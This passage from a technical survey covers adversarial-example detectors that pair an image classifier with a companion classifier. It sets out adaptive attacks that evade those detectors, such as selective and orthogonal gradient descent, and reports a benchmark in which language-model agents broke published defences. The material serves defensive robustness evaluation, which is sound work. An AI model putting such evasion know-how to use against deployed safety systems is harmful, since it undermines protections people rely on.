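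Detections from the two models match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently. The usual measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical threshold is 50%. The consistency score, C, is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the first model's objects that have a match and the fraction of the second's. If one model detects ten objects, the other detects eight, and six match, the fractions are 0.60 and 0.75 and C is 0.67. The defence treats a low score as a sign of an attack, so it needs no training or attack examples.

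Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, attacking one model at a time using PGD with a budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, and most exceeded 95%. The best pairs, at 99.9%, had similar designs and the same type of backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. Attacks transferred easily between such models. An attack on Faster R-CNN, an object detector, reduced its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images reduced the score of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of a segmentation model with a transformer backbone fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

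A classifier returns one label from a short list, so two fooled classifiers can easily return the same wrong one. An object detector returns many boxes, each with a position, a size and a label, and two failing detectors are very unlikely to produce the same set. In Chen and colleagues' example, the attack produced many more false riders and motorcycles in Faster R-CNN than in Mask R-CNN. Transfer therefore helps the defender here, because it makes both models fail in different ways. Similar models also agree more closely on natural images, which widens the gap between natural and adversarial agreement that the defence relies on.

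PID, by contrast, works less well when attacks transfer to its second classifier. The effect of perturbation size fits this account. When Han and colleagues raised PGD's perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255 against an ordinary VGG19, PID's AUC fell slightly, from 99.81% to 98.54%. The AUC of Chen and colleagues' method rose as the budget grew from 1/255 to 16/255. A companion classifier should therefore resist attacks on F, while a companion with richer outputs may only need to respond to them differently.

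The score can miss an attack on a single object because it averages over the whole scene. Suppose a street contains ten objects and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the first model only. Nine objects still match, and C is 0.95, which is higher than the 0.91 that one of Chen and colleagues' pairs averaged on natural images. Their PGD attacks disrupted the whole scene, which is much easier to detect. However, they report that the system also detected a physical patch designed to interfere with traffic sign recognition.

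### The designs side by side

The table lists what is needed to build each companion. At run time, every design except the multi-task one requires at least one network in addition to F.

| Companion type | What differs from F | Training cost | Attack examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet companion (SID) | Input: a weighted sum of wavelet sub-bands | One full-size network and a small detector | Yes, for the detector |
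| Jointly trained ensemble (Bagnall and colleagues) | Responses to random noise | Five networks trained together | Only to tune the noise level |
| Second architecture (Monteiro and colleagues) | Network architecture | One full-size network and an SVM | Yes, for the SVM |
| Shuffled blocks (Alam and colleagues) | Order of large image blocks | One full-size network | No |
| Keyed shuffling (Osakabe and colleagues) | Secret order of values within small blocks | One full-size network and a detector, again for each new key | Yes, for the detector |
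| Triplet network (Adam and colleagues) | Training goal: similarity between images | One network | No |
| Vision transformer or CLIP (Han and colleagues) | Architecture and usually pretraining | Fine-tuning of a large pretrained model, or none with CLIP | No |
| Second task (Chen and colleagues) | Task and form of output | None if the system already performs both tasks | No |

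## Attacks that fool both classifiers at once

An adaptive attacker usually tries to fool F and D together by gradient descent on a joint loss:

L(F(x′), t) + λ·D(x′)

Here t is the target label, and λ sets the balance between fooling F and escaping detection. The method works only if every part of the defence is differentiable, which is true of SID because F, G and D are all ordinary networks.

### Ten detectors and the choice of loss

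Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined by designing a loss for each. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector by Gong and colleagues without using a weighted sum. The detector is a separate network with a single output, z, which is positive for images that look attacked. Carlini and Wagner merged it with F into one classifier with an additional class, "attacked". The ordinary classes keep F's logits, and the additional class's logit is (z + 1) times the largest of them.

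Suppose F's logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 5 and 0. If z is 0.4, the "attacked" class scores 7, so the merged classifier outputs "attacked". If z falls to −0.2, the "attacked" class scores 4, so the output is "dog". The attacker therefore only has to make the merged classifier output "dog", which is an ordinary targeted attack. On MNIST, this attack succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network.

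Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear. No fixed weight is suitable if one of the quantities it balances varies by several orders of magnitude during the search.

### SID's own white-box test

Tian and colleagues used the plain weighted sum to test SID against an attacker who knows everything about it. They took 1,000 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN and looked for the change r that maximises

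L(x + r, y) + α·l(x + r, "attacked"), with ‖r‖₂ < η

Here L is F's loss on the correct label y, l is the detector D's loss on the correct verdict, and α plays the role of λ. Raising both losses pushes F towards a wrong label and D towards a wrong verdict.

SID's AUC fell only slightly, by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points across all eight combinations of dataset, training attack and perturbation size. For a detector trained on large BIM perturbations on CIFAR-10, it fell from 99.81% to 98.31%. Tian and colleagues concluded that SID has "promising robustness" against white-box attacks.

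The paper's main text doesn't give the value of α or the share of white-box images that fooled F, and the result is hard to interpret without them. If α is very small, the attack is almost the same as an oblivious one, so the AUC would barely change however weak the defence was.

### How a weighted sum wastes the budget

Early attacks on undefended classifiers required tuning a similar weight, which balanced the size of the change to the input against the classifier's loss. PGD removed the need for this weight by fixing the maximum size in advance and enforcing it by clipping alone.

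Bryniarski and colleagues point out that adding a detector gives the attacker two conditions that depend on a network's output, and clipping can enforce neither. Combining the conditions in a weighted sum often leads to what they call perturbation waste, where the attack satisfies one condition by a wide margin and fails the other.

Suppose the budget allows ten units of progress, and an image needs six to fool F and four to fool D. A successful attack exists, but if λ splits the progress evenly, the attack fails because F gets only five units while D gets one more than it needs. Another image might need three units for F and seven for D, which would require a different λ.

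The right weight can also change during a single attack. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the target logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that F gives to the target. This size falls from nearly 1 at the start, when p is close to zero, to 0.01 when p reaches 0.99. Other things being equal, a λ that balances the two terms at the start makes the detector's term a hundred times stronger than F's by then. Bryniarski and colleagues note that, in the worst case, no fixed λ works for the whole search.

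The weight does not always matter this much. *A Few Large Shifts*, a 2025 paper on a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, reports an adaptive attack with the weight λ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a false positive rate of 5%, between 77% and 79% of attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection for all three values. Testing several values at least shows whether the result depends on the weight. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector for batches of images, uses a joint loss without an adjustable weight. It sums the images' classification losses and subtracts one detection statistic for the batch, so the balance between the two terms may depend on the batch size.

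### Selective gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid λ by working on one condition at a time. Their selective attack repeats these steps:

1. Run F on the current image.
2. If F does not output t, take a step that lowers F's loss, ignoring D.
3. If F outputs t, take a step that lowers D's score, ignoring F's loss.
4. Clip the image to the perturbation budget.

In the example with ten units of progress, the attack takes steps against F only until F outputs the target, leaving the rest of the budget for D. If a step against D changes F's label back, the next step is against F again. The relative sizes of the two gradients no longer matter because the attack never adds them together.

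The attack keeps lowering D's score even after D accepts the image. This does no harm because F already gives the target label, and it helps the image get past a detector with a stricter threshold.

Selective descent has trouble when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because a step that lowers F's loss then raises D's score, and vice versa. The attack can go back and forth, undoing its own progress.

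### Orthogonal gradient descent

The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. Write ∇L for the gradient of F's loss and ∇D for the gradient of the detector's score. The attack moves against one of these directions:

If F does not output t: ∇L − (∇L·∇D / ‖∇D‖²) ∇D

If F outputs t: ∇D − (∇D·∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L

The subtracted term in the first line is the projection of ∇L onto ∇D, the part of F's gradient that lies along the detector's. The remainder is perpendicular to ∇D, so a small step along it leaves D's score almost unchanged. The second line reverses the roles of the two gradients.

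The formula printed in the paper has the two vectors swapped under the usual projection notation. Its first line subtracts the projection of ∇D onto ∇L, which leaves a multiple of ∇L. According to the accompanying text, the result should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient, as it is in the version above.

A two-pixel example makes the difference concrete. Suppose ∇L is (4, 0) and ∇D is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4 and the squared length of ∇D is 2, so the projection of ∇L onto ∇D is −2 × (−1, 1) = (2, −2). Subtracting this from (4, 0) gives (2, 2). The table shows the effect of moving against each direction with a step size of 0.1, to first order:

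| Method | Direction | Change in F's loss | Change in D's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, working on F | (4, 0) | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Joint loss with λ = 1 | (3, 1) | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Orthogonal, working on F | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, working on D | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.1 |

The joint loss makes the image more suspicious to D, despite including a term meant to make it less so. The orthogonal step makes less progress against F but does not raise D's score. The swapped formula would give (5, 0), which raises D's score by 0.5.

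The joint loss would also give the direction (2, 2) with λ = 2, and a multiple of (0, 1) with λ = 4. So when the gradients conflict, orthogonal descent is equivalent to a joint loss whose weight the attacker recalculates at every step, which is why it can succeed where every fixed λ fails.

Using the orthogonal direction is a disadvantage when the gradients agree. If ∇D were (1, 1), moving against ∇L = (4, 0) would lower both F's loss and D's score, whereas moving against the orthogonal direction, (2, −2), would lower only F's loss. Clipping the step after the attacker has calculated it can also make it no longer orthogonal to ∇D.

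### SID under the new attacks

Bryniarski and colleagues tested SID on CIFAR-10 with Tian and colleagues' own code and trained models. They chose a random wrong class as the target for each image. Their two L∞ budgets were 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and 0.031, or about 8/255. SR@50 is the attacker's success rate when the detector rejects half of all natural images:

| Attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
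|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |

The original evaluation implied an SR@5 of at most 9% at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, even rejecting half of all natural images would stop only 1.6% of orthogonal attacks. The detector's AUC was below 50%, so it generally scored attacked images as less suspicious than natural ones.

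The perturbations behind this result were small. An L∞ change of 0.01 to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.55. Tian and colleagues had considered SID particularly good at detecting small perturbations.

The experiment proves that many images within the budget fool both F and SID, and that Tian and colleagues' attack failed to find them. Perturbation waste is a likely explanation for this failure, but the experiment does not confirm it, because Bryniarski and colleagues report no trial of the original attack with other values of α.

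They also broke three defences that do not use a companion classifier. At ε = 0.01, the success rates at a 5% false positive rate were:

| Defence | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Honeypots, which plant patterns in F to lure attackers | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis, which reads F's internal activations | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
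| Steganalysis, which looks for unusual relations between pixels | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

Orthogonal descent did much worse than selective descent on Dense Layer Analysis, perhaps because it gave up progress on both objectives where their gradients agreed. A defender who tested only the orthogonal attack at this budget would have overestimated the defence's strength. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly and say that evaluators must adapt attacks to each defence.

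### Why a second network adds so little

SID's companion makes a successful attack more complicated but not much harder to compute. The attacker runs the image through F, G and D, then backpropagates through all three to get the gradient of D's score. Each step takes roughly twice the computation of an attack on F alone.

The attacker also has far more values to change than conditions to meet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while F and G produce 20 logits between them, and D receives only the ten differences. For small changes, each logit shifts by a weighted sum of the changes in the colour values, so an attacker can usually choose all 20 shifts independently. The defence then depends entirely on whether the necessary change fits within the budget.

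A linear approximation gives a sense of how much larger that change has to be. Suppose that F and G each need "dog" to gain the same amount, a, over "cat", and that the gradients of this margin both have length s. Fooling F alone takes a change of Euclidean length a/s. The shortest change that fools both has length

(a/s) · √(2/(1 + c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they are parallel, the second classifier adds nothing to the cost. If they are perpendicular, the change must be 1.41 times as long. To double the length, the gradients have to be 120 degrees apart.

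Adam and colleagues trained their networks to have perpendicular gradients, which greatly reduces the transfer of attacks between them. However, an attacker who targets both networks needs a change only 41% longer than one that fools a single network. Under an L∞ budget, the change may not need to be any larger, because if the two networks rely on different pixels, the attacker can change both sets by the full amount.

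Two accurate classifiers can hardly have gradients that point in nearly opposite directions everywhere, since both have to recognise real dogs. If they did, the defence would be much stronger, because any small change to an image that raised F's dog score would lower G's.

Attackers cannot directly calculate gradients through a detector with non-differentiable steps, but they can often work around this. The steganalysis defence, for example, counts how often particular pixel differences occur, and small changes to the image either leave these counts the same or make them jump. Bryniarski and colleagues trained a substitute detector on a smooth approximation of the counts and used its gradients to attack the original detector, with a success rate of 98.8%.

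### Adaptive attacks on other designs

Bagnall and colleagues ran joint attacks on their ensemble of five networks, which flags images on which its members disagree. The attacker increases the networks' classification loss plus λ times their agreement, hoping that they will settle on the same wrong label. The table gives their results for BIM on CIFAR-10, with an average L2 change of about 1.0 in every case. The last column follows from the other two:

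| λ | Detected | Accuracy on accepted images | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (classification loss only) | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.27 | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 59.4% | 37% |

The most important measure for the defender is the share of images that pass the detector with a wrong label. At λ = 0.27, this share is about half with or without the agreement term in the attack, compared with about 15% without an attack. Bagnall and colleagues consider this weight well chosen because it lowers the detection rate while keeping accuracy low. Increasing λ makes more images pass the detector but leaves more of them with the correct label. Selective or orthogonal descent might do better, since neither requires this trade-off.

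Han and colleagues tested PID, which flags an image if the companion gives a low probability to F's label. Their adaptive attack pushes both models towards the same wrong label by minimising

L(F(x + r), t) + λ·L(G(x + r), t)

with λ = 1 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. G is a vision transformer. The AUCs were:

| Dataset | Primary classifier | PGD on F alone | PGD on F and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.54% | 58.13% |
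| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 96.17% | 86.00% |

With an ordinary F on CIFAR-10, PID becomes little better than guessing. Han and colleagues explain this by citing a 2021 study by Mahmood and colleagues, which found that convolutional networks and vision transformers are both vulnerable to attack. They also cite its finding that attacks made for convolutional networks rarely fool transformers. The two findings are compatible because poor transfer protects a mixed pair against someone who attacks only one model, but an attacker with the gradients of both does not need transfer.

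An adversarially trained F helps considerably, probably because fooling it uses much more of the budget and leaves less for G. The AUC of 87.19% is far better than SID's under attack, but it may be too optimistic because Han and colleagues used only the joint loss with a fixed weight. A stronger attack could lower all four adaptive AUCs, so they are best read as upper bounds.

Setting the weight λ to 1 may be especially unsuitable when F is robust. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's outputs changed about 16 times as steeply as a robust network's. If the transformer G is similarly steep, its term will dominate the sum, and the attack may fool G while F still gives the correct label. PID would give such an image a high score because the models disagree, even though the attack has failed. If the test counted these images as attacks, they would raise the AUC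 without making the system safer. Han and colleagues do not report the share of images that both fooled F and escaped detection, which would show how safe the system is.

Selective descent would be easy to apply to PID. The attacker would optimise against F until it output t, then against G, and return to F whenever F's label changed.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

Han and colleagues reply that adaptive attacks of this kind are an "idealized scenario", since the attacker has complete knowledge of both classifiers and the detection method. Many real attackers would not have the trained weights of F, G or D, so the reply has some force, though how much depends on how well the defence protects against attackers who know less.

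Bagnall and colleagues repeated the attack on their ensemble for an attacker who knows the design and has the training data but lacks the trained parameters. Hiding the parameters gave almost no protection, although access to the same training data is a generous assumption in the attacker's favour. With λ = 0.27, the detection rate rose from 27.1% to 43.2%, but accuracy on the accepted images fell from 32.2% to 16.7%. As a result, about 47% of images passed with a wrong label, compared with 49% for the attacker who knew everything.

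Carlini and Wagner make the weaker assumption that a limited-knowledge attacker has to train the substitute on separate data of similar size and quality. They report breaking the detectors in this setting too.

PID's companion may be even easier to obtain than a substitute. If the defender uses a publicly available pretrained model, an attacker who guesses which one can download it and compute its gradients. Fine-tuning the model, as Han and colleagues do for CIFAR-10, would change the defender's copy, but it might remain similar enough to the public one for attacks to transfer.

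Secrecy can still help against attackers who have few attempts and no suitable training data. But a defender who relies on it has to show that attacks developed on plausible substitutes fail against the real system, and testing against oblivious attacks does not show this.

### Automating the attack

Even an attacker with full access to a defence has needed expertise to design a suitable loss and make the defence's code differentiable. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The defences include adversarially trained classifiers, systems that try to remove perturbations, and detectors that reject suspicious images.

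The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return attacked versions of the images. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on natural images. Carlini and colleagues' agent works in four stages:

1. It writes a function that runs the defence on an image and returns the class probabilities.
2. It makes that function differentiable.
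3. It tries FGSM to check that the gradients are useful.
4. It extends FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on published defences in the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025. It got 31 of the 51 implementations through the first stage, 22 through the second and 13 through the third, and it broke 11, or about 21%. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself. The agents had particular trouble with old software and broke none of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence across the models tested.

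The scores were higher in the July 2025 conference version, where Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

The scores do not measure success against dual-classifier defences. To attack SID, an agent would also have to combine the conditions on F and D. Plain PGD does not do this, but selective descent does and needs only a few more lines of code. The benchmark gives agents the defence's source code, so the agents replace an attacker's expertise but not their access to the system. Defenders can use the same agents to look for adaptive attacks before publishing or deploying a design.

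## Training against an attacker who targets the whole defence

SID's companion and detector are not trained on attacks aimed at them. Some recent detectors are tested against joint attacks, including *USAD* and *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector from one network to another. A designer can also train the defence on joint attacks, as adversarial training does for a single classifier.

### The objective when the attacker responds

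With F fixed and S(x) = F(x) − G(x), the designer looks for the companion and detector that solve

min over G and D of E[ ℓ(D(S(x)), natural) + max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(D(S(x′)), attacked) ]

where A(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and F mislabels x′ }

E is an average over natural images, and ℓ is D's cross-entropy loss with the named verdict as the correct one. The first loss is high when D rejects a natural image. The second is high when D accepts an attacked image, so the attacker looks for an image that fools F while keeping S(x′) typical of natural images. If no image within the budget fools F, A(x) is empty and the second loss is omitted.

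| Part of the problem | Fixed adversarial set | Attacker who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | F and G must agree | D must accept them |
| Attacked images | One x̂ per image, found once | The worst x′ near each image, found again whenever G or D changes |
| Aim of the attack | Fool F | Fool F and keep the disagreement low |
| Result of a perfect solution | D catches the attacks on the list | D catches every successful attack within the budget around the training images |

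The condition that F mislabels x′ is necessary because without it, A(x) would contain x itself, and the objective would train D to label the same image as both natural and attacked.

This condition also makes the problem harder, because the inner search must meet two non-linear conditions that can conflict, as in any joint attack. *A Few Large Shifts* measured this conflict for part of its layer-based detector, using 1,000 images that PGD had altered to fool F. The gradient for fooling F and the gradient for lowering the detector's score had a median cosine similarity of −0.76, meaning they pointed in largely opposite directions.

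A weak attack does more damage in training than in testing. If the inner attack fails, the loss falls and the designer believes G and D have become robust, although they have only learned to resist a weak attack.

The search must also run again at every training step. Ordinary training of G takes one forward and backward pass per image. A seven-step attack takes seven passes through each of F and G, and training G on both the natural and the attacked copy takes two more, for a total of about 16. Attacking less often saves computation but leaves G training on outdated attacks. On MNIST, Hamm and Mehra alternated between FGSM and retraining for 80 rounds, and only the classifiers from late rounds were moderately robust to attacks other than the one they had just trained on.

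### A companion trained on joint attacks

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a dual classifier that comes close to this objective. F is an ordinary ResNet-18 with fixed weights, and G starts as a copy of it. For each training image x with correct label y, they choose a wrong label t and search within an L∞ budget of 8/255 for the x̃ that minimises

L(F(x̃), t) − L(G(x̃), y) + 0.05 · Γ(x̃, t)

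The first term pushes F towards t, and the second pushes G away from the correct label. Γ is small when F's internal activations resemble those of natural images of class t. They then update G to lower

L(G(x), y) + 1.5 · L(G(x̃), y) + 0.5 · KL(F(x) ‖ G(x))

so that G learns the correct label for both copies. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far G's probabilities are from F's and keeps the two classifiers close on natural images. The detector uses PID's score, one minus the probability that G gives to F's label. Its thresholds, one per class, aim to reject 5% of natural images.

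The method departs from the full objective in two ways. First, D is a fixed rule whose thresholds the designers set after training. Second, the inner attack pushes G away from y instead of towards t, although evading the detector requires G to support F's wrong label. If F outputs "dog" and the attack moves G from "cat" to "truck", the attack has satisfied the second term, but the detector still flags the image. Some of the training attacks may therefore be easier to detect than those used against G after training.

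Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested with stronger attacks than they used in training. They ran PGD for 80 steps instead of seven, and also used APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, and AutoAttack followed by PGD steps that take the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the images that fooled F still passed the detector under each of these attacks, and the AUC was about 79%. This improves on SID, which stopped none of Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks at the same budget and false positive rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test against orthogonal descent.

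An attack that limited the L2 distance to 3.0 did much better, with 95.6% of successful attacks passing the detector. Its budget was also larger, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. On STL-10, whose images normally measure 96 × 96 pixels, the same L∞ change gives an L2 distance of 5.2, which is more than the L2 attack's limit of 3.0. The L2 attack passed the detector only 37.6% of the time on that dataset, compared with 51.3% for PGD. The relative size of the budgets probably accounts for much of the difference between the datasets.

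G's lower accuracy also helps the attacker. On natural CIFAR-10 images, F's accuracy is 92.98% and G's is 85.70%, so F is right and G is wrong on at least 7.28% of them. Since the system rejects only 5.55% of natural images, it accepts some on which G's top label differs from F's. An attacker therefore only needs to raise G's probability for F's label past the threshold, which doesn't always require changing G's top label.

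### One detector per class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, found a way to remove F from the inner search. Their method, later renamed generative adversarial training, uses one detector hₖ for each class k. If F labels an image "dog", the "dog" detector decides whether to accept it. Each detector solves

min over hₖ of E over x not in class k of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(hₖ(x + r), 0) ] + E over x in class k of L(hₖ(x), 1)

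where 1 means "a natural member of class k" and 0 means "an attack". For the "dog" detector, the attacks start from cats, trucks and other images that are not dogs, so the training never asks the detector to give one image both verdicts. This is why Yin and colleagues can drop the condition that F outputs k. The maximum without the condition is at least as high as the maximum with it, so a low training loss also covers the attacks that fool F. The price is that each detector has to resist many images that F would have classified correctly, and that CIFAR-10 needs ten adversarially trained networks.

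Yin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detectors on 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and tested two of them with up to 500 steps. The AUC fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 92.0% for one and from 95.5% to 95.0% for the other. For the whole system, they counted an error only when F mislabelled an attacked image and the detector accepted it. Their combined attack first fooled F and then raised the highest score from any wrong class's detector.

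Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that this attack wastes effort. If F labels an attacked cat "dog", raising the "truck" detector's score achieves nothing. They instead targeted each wrong class in turn, making F output that class and then raising only that class's detector score. With 100 PGD steps per class and a 5% false positive rate, they cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They also attacked a version without F, which returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, and cut its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

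The detectors had seemed robust when the same attack ran for longer, but an attack with a better loss removed almost two thirds of the system's robust accuracy. Vashagh and Razavi-Far got similar results from PGD, APGD and refined AutoAttack, but these may also overstate robustness, because all three attacks can miss the same weaknesses if the loss they optimise is poor.

The defence still kept some accuracy, however. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues thought it unlikely to fall much further. They also suggested that training all the detectors on every attacked image might help, because the existing training keeps the wrong classes' detector scores low on those images but does nothing to keep the correct class's score high.

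### RADAR

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, keep both conditions in the inner search. Their method, RADAR, leaves F unchanged and trains a separate network that looks at the image and outputs "benign" or "adversarial". This network is not a companion, since it does not classify the image's contents. The detector first learns from ordinary PGD attacks on F, and RADAR then repeats these steps for 20 passes through the data:

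1. Take a batch of natural images.
2. Use orthogonal gradient descent to attack F and the current detector together.
3. Mix the natural and attacked images in equal numbers.
4. Update the detector to tell them apart.

Lapid and colleagues tested six detector architectures with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Before RADAR, the detectors caught ordinary PGD almost perfectly but usually failed against adaptive attacks. The table gives the average SR@5 over the six:

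| Dataset | Orthogonal, before | Orthogonal, after | Selective, before | Selective, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

These are by far the best results for any detector under adaptive attack, but there is good reason to doubt them. RADAR is tested against the same orthogonal attack it trains on, with the same budget, and against selective descent, which is a similar attack.

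The results at other budgets are more worrying. Lapid and colleagues found that attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew, with an SR@5 of up to 17% at some smaller budgets. A perfect attack would never become less successful with a larger budget, because an attacker who may change each colour value by 16/255 may also make any smaller change. The attack at 16/255 must therefore have missed perturbations that existed, and the near-zero figures understate what a better attacker could do.

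The step size may be part of the problem. Each step moved a colour value by up to 0.03, almost half the budget of 0.063, which is too coarse for fine adjustments. Such steps may also leave a pattern that the detector can learn, which would help explain why detectors trained on attacks against one classifier usually had an AUC of at least 99% on attacks against others. Lapid and colleagues observed that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness, but an attack with uninformative gradients or badly chosen steps would also stall.

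The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* also reports almost 100% robust accuracy at budgets of 0.01 and 8/255, far above SID's. It acknowledges that training against L∞ attacks may not protect against other kinds, and that the method takes a lot of computation. With 100 attack steps and two gradients per step, each natural image needs about 200 passes before the detector can train on it.

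*Shapes are not enough* (2026) also trains a separate detector on generated attacks and reports that the attack success rate falls to 5–8%. The test attacks come from other training runs, so the result measures resistance to transferred attacks, not to an attacker who targets the detector.

### Counting accuracy when the system can refuse

A different approach is to make F itself robust and add a detector to catch the attacks that remain. Judging the combination requires a measure that allows for rejection. *A Few Large Shifts* uses two:

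- System clean accuracy is the share of natural images that F labels correctly and the detector accepts.
- System robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that F labels correctly or the detector rejects.

Neither robust accuracy nor clean accuracy is enough alone, because a system that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of 100% and a clean accuracy of zero. Lapid and colleagues argue that RADAR avoids any trade-off between the two because F does not change, but a detector with a 5% false positive rate still withholds F's answer on one natural image in 20.

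The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. In one test of *A Few Large Shifts*, with an ordinary F and oblivious FGSM attacks, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 88.5% but raised robust accuracy from 71.4% to 91.5%. If all failures matter equally, the higher rate is better only when attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs.

### Pairing a detector with a robust primary classifier

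The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* learns only from natural images. It checks whether F's earlier layers are consistent with its final ones, and whether F's output is unusually sensitive to small transformations of the image. When the researchers added it to an adversarially trained F, robust accuracy under their adaptive attack rose from 55.88% to 83.08%. They also tried two less robust classifiers. The columns for accepted images follow from the reported figures:

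| F alone | Rejected | Accepted, correct label | Accepted, wrong label | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 5.31% | 22.56% | 77.44% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 10.83% | 25.43% | 74.57% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 10.05% | 16.92% | 83.08% |

The 83.08% consists mostly of refusals. Out of 100 attacked images, the system rejects 73, labels 10 correctly and mislabels 17. A car that needs a label would get the correct one only 10% of the time, far less often than from F alone.

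The detector is also less effective on the attacked images that matter most, those that F mislabels. It rejects only 62% of them, compared with about 82% of those that F still labels correctly. If its decisions were independent of F's errors, the system would reach 88.10%. The paper does not state the false positive rate on natural images for these results.

In a second experiment, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%, system robust accuracy was about 93% with an adversarially trained F and 21–23% with the same detector and an ordinary F. The 93% is not comparable with the 83.08%, because it covers only images that F classified correctly before the attack. Most of the improvement seems to come from F, since the same change of classifier raised the accuracy of BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large pretrained model, from 19% to 93% at a false positive rate of 25%.

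The second experiment used a joint loss with a fixed weight, which may waste much of the budget. The researchers also tried orthogonal descent with the ordinary F, but it was weaker than the weighted attack and left a robust accuracy of 34%. They list stronger optimisation and more restarts as future work, so the 93% is best read as an upper limit.

A robust F could also work with a companion trained on joint attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used an ordinary F, but PID resisted joint attacks much better with a robust one. The combination is therefore worth testing, although the predictions of two robust classifiers can differ less.

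## What can and cannot be guaranteed

The robustness figures for these defences were all measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower any of them. A proof can cover every attack, including those nobody has tried, but only for systems that meet its assumptions.

### How different two accurate classifiers can be

*TRS* (2021) gives bounds on transfer between two classifiers, F and G. Under its definition, an attack transfers if F and G both label the natural image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's target label. A detector that only compares labels would miss every such attack.

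The lower bound concerns targeted attacks on F with an L2 budget of ε. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − R − [ε(1 + α) − p(1 − α)] / (ε − q) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − q)] · √(2 − 2S)

- α is the share of attacks that fail against F.
- R is the sum of F's and G's error rates on natural images.
- S is the smallest cosine between the gradients of F's and G's losses, over all images and labels.
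- p is the least distance that a successful attack moves down the slope of F's loss for the target label.
- q is the distance down the slope of G's loss that is enough to fool G on any image.

Both distances include an allowance for curvature. This allowance depends on β, the fastest rate at which either gradient changes from point to point, which is small for a smooth model.

In the proof, an attack that fools F moves the input at least p down F's slope. If the gradient directions of F and G have a cosine of at least S, they differ by at most √(2 − 2S), so the same attack moves the input at least p − ε√(2 − 2S) down G's slope. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then bounds how often the movement down G's slope falls short of q.

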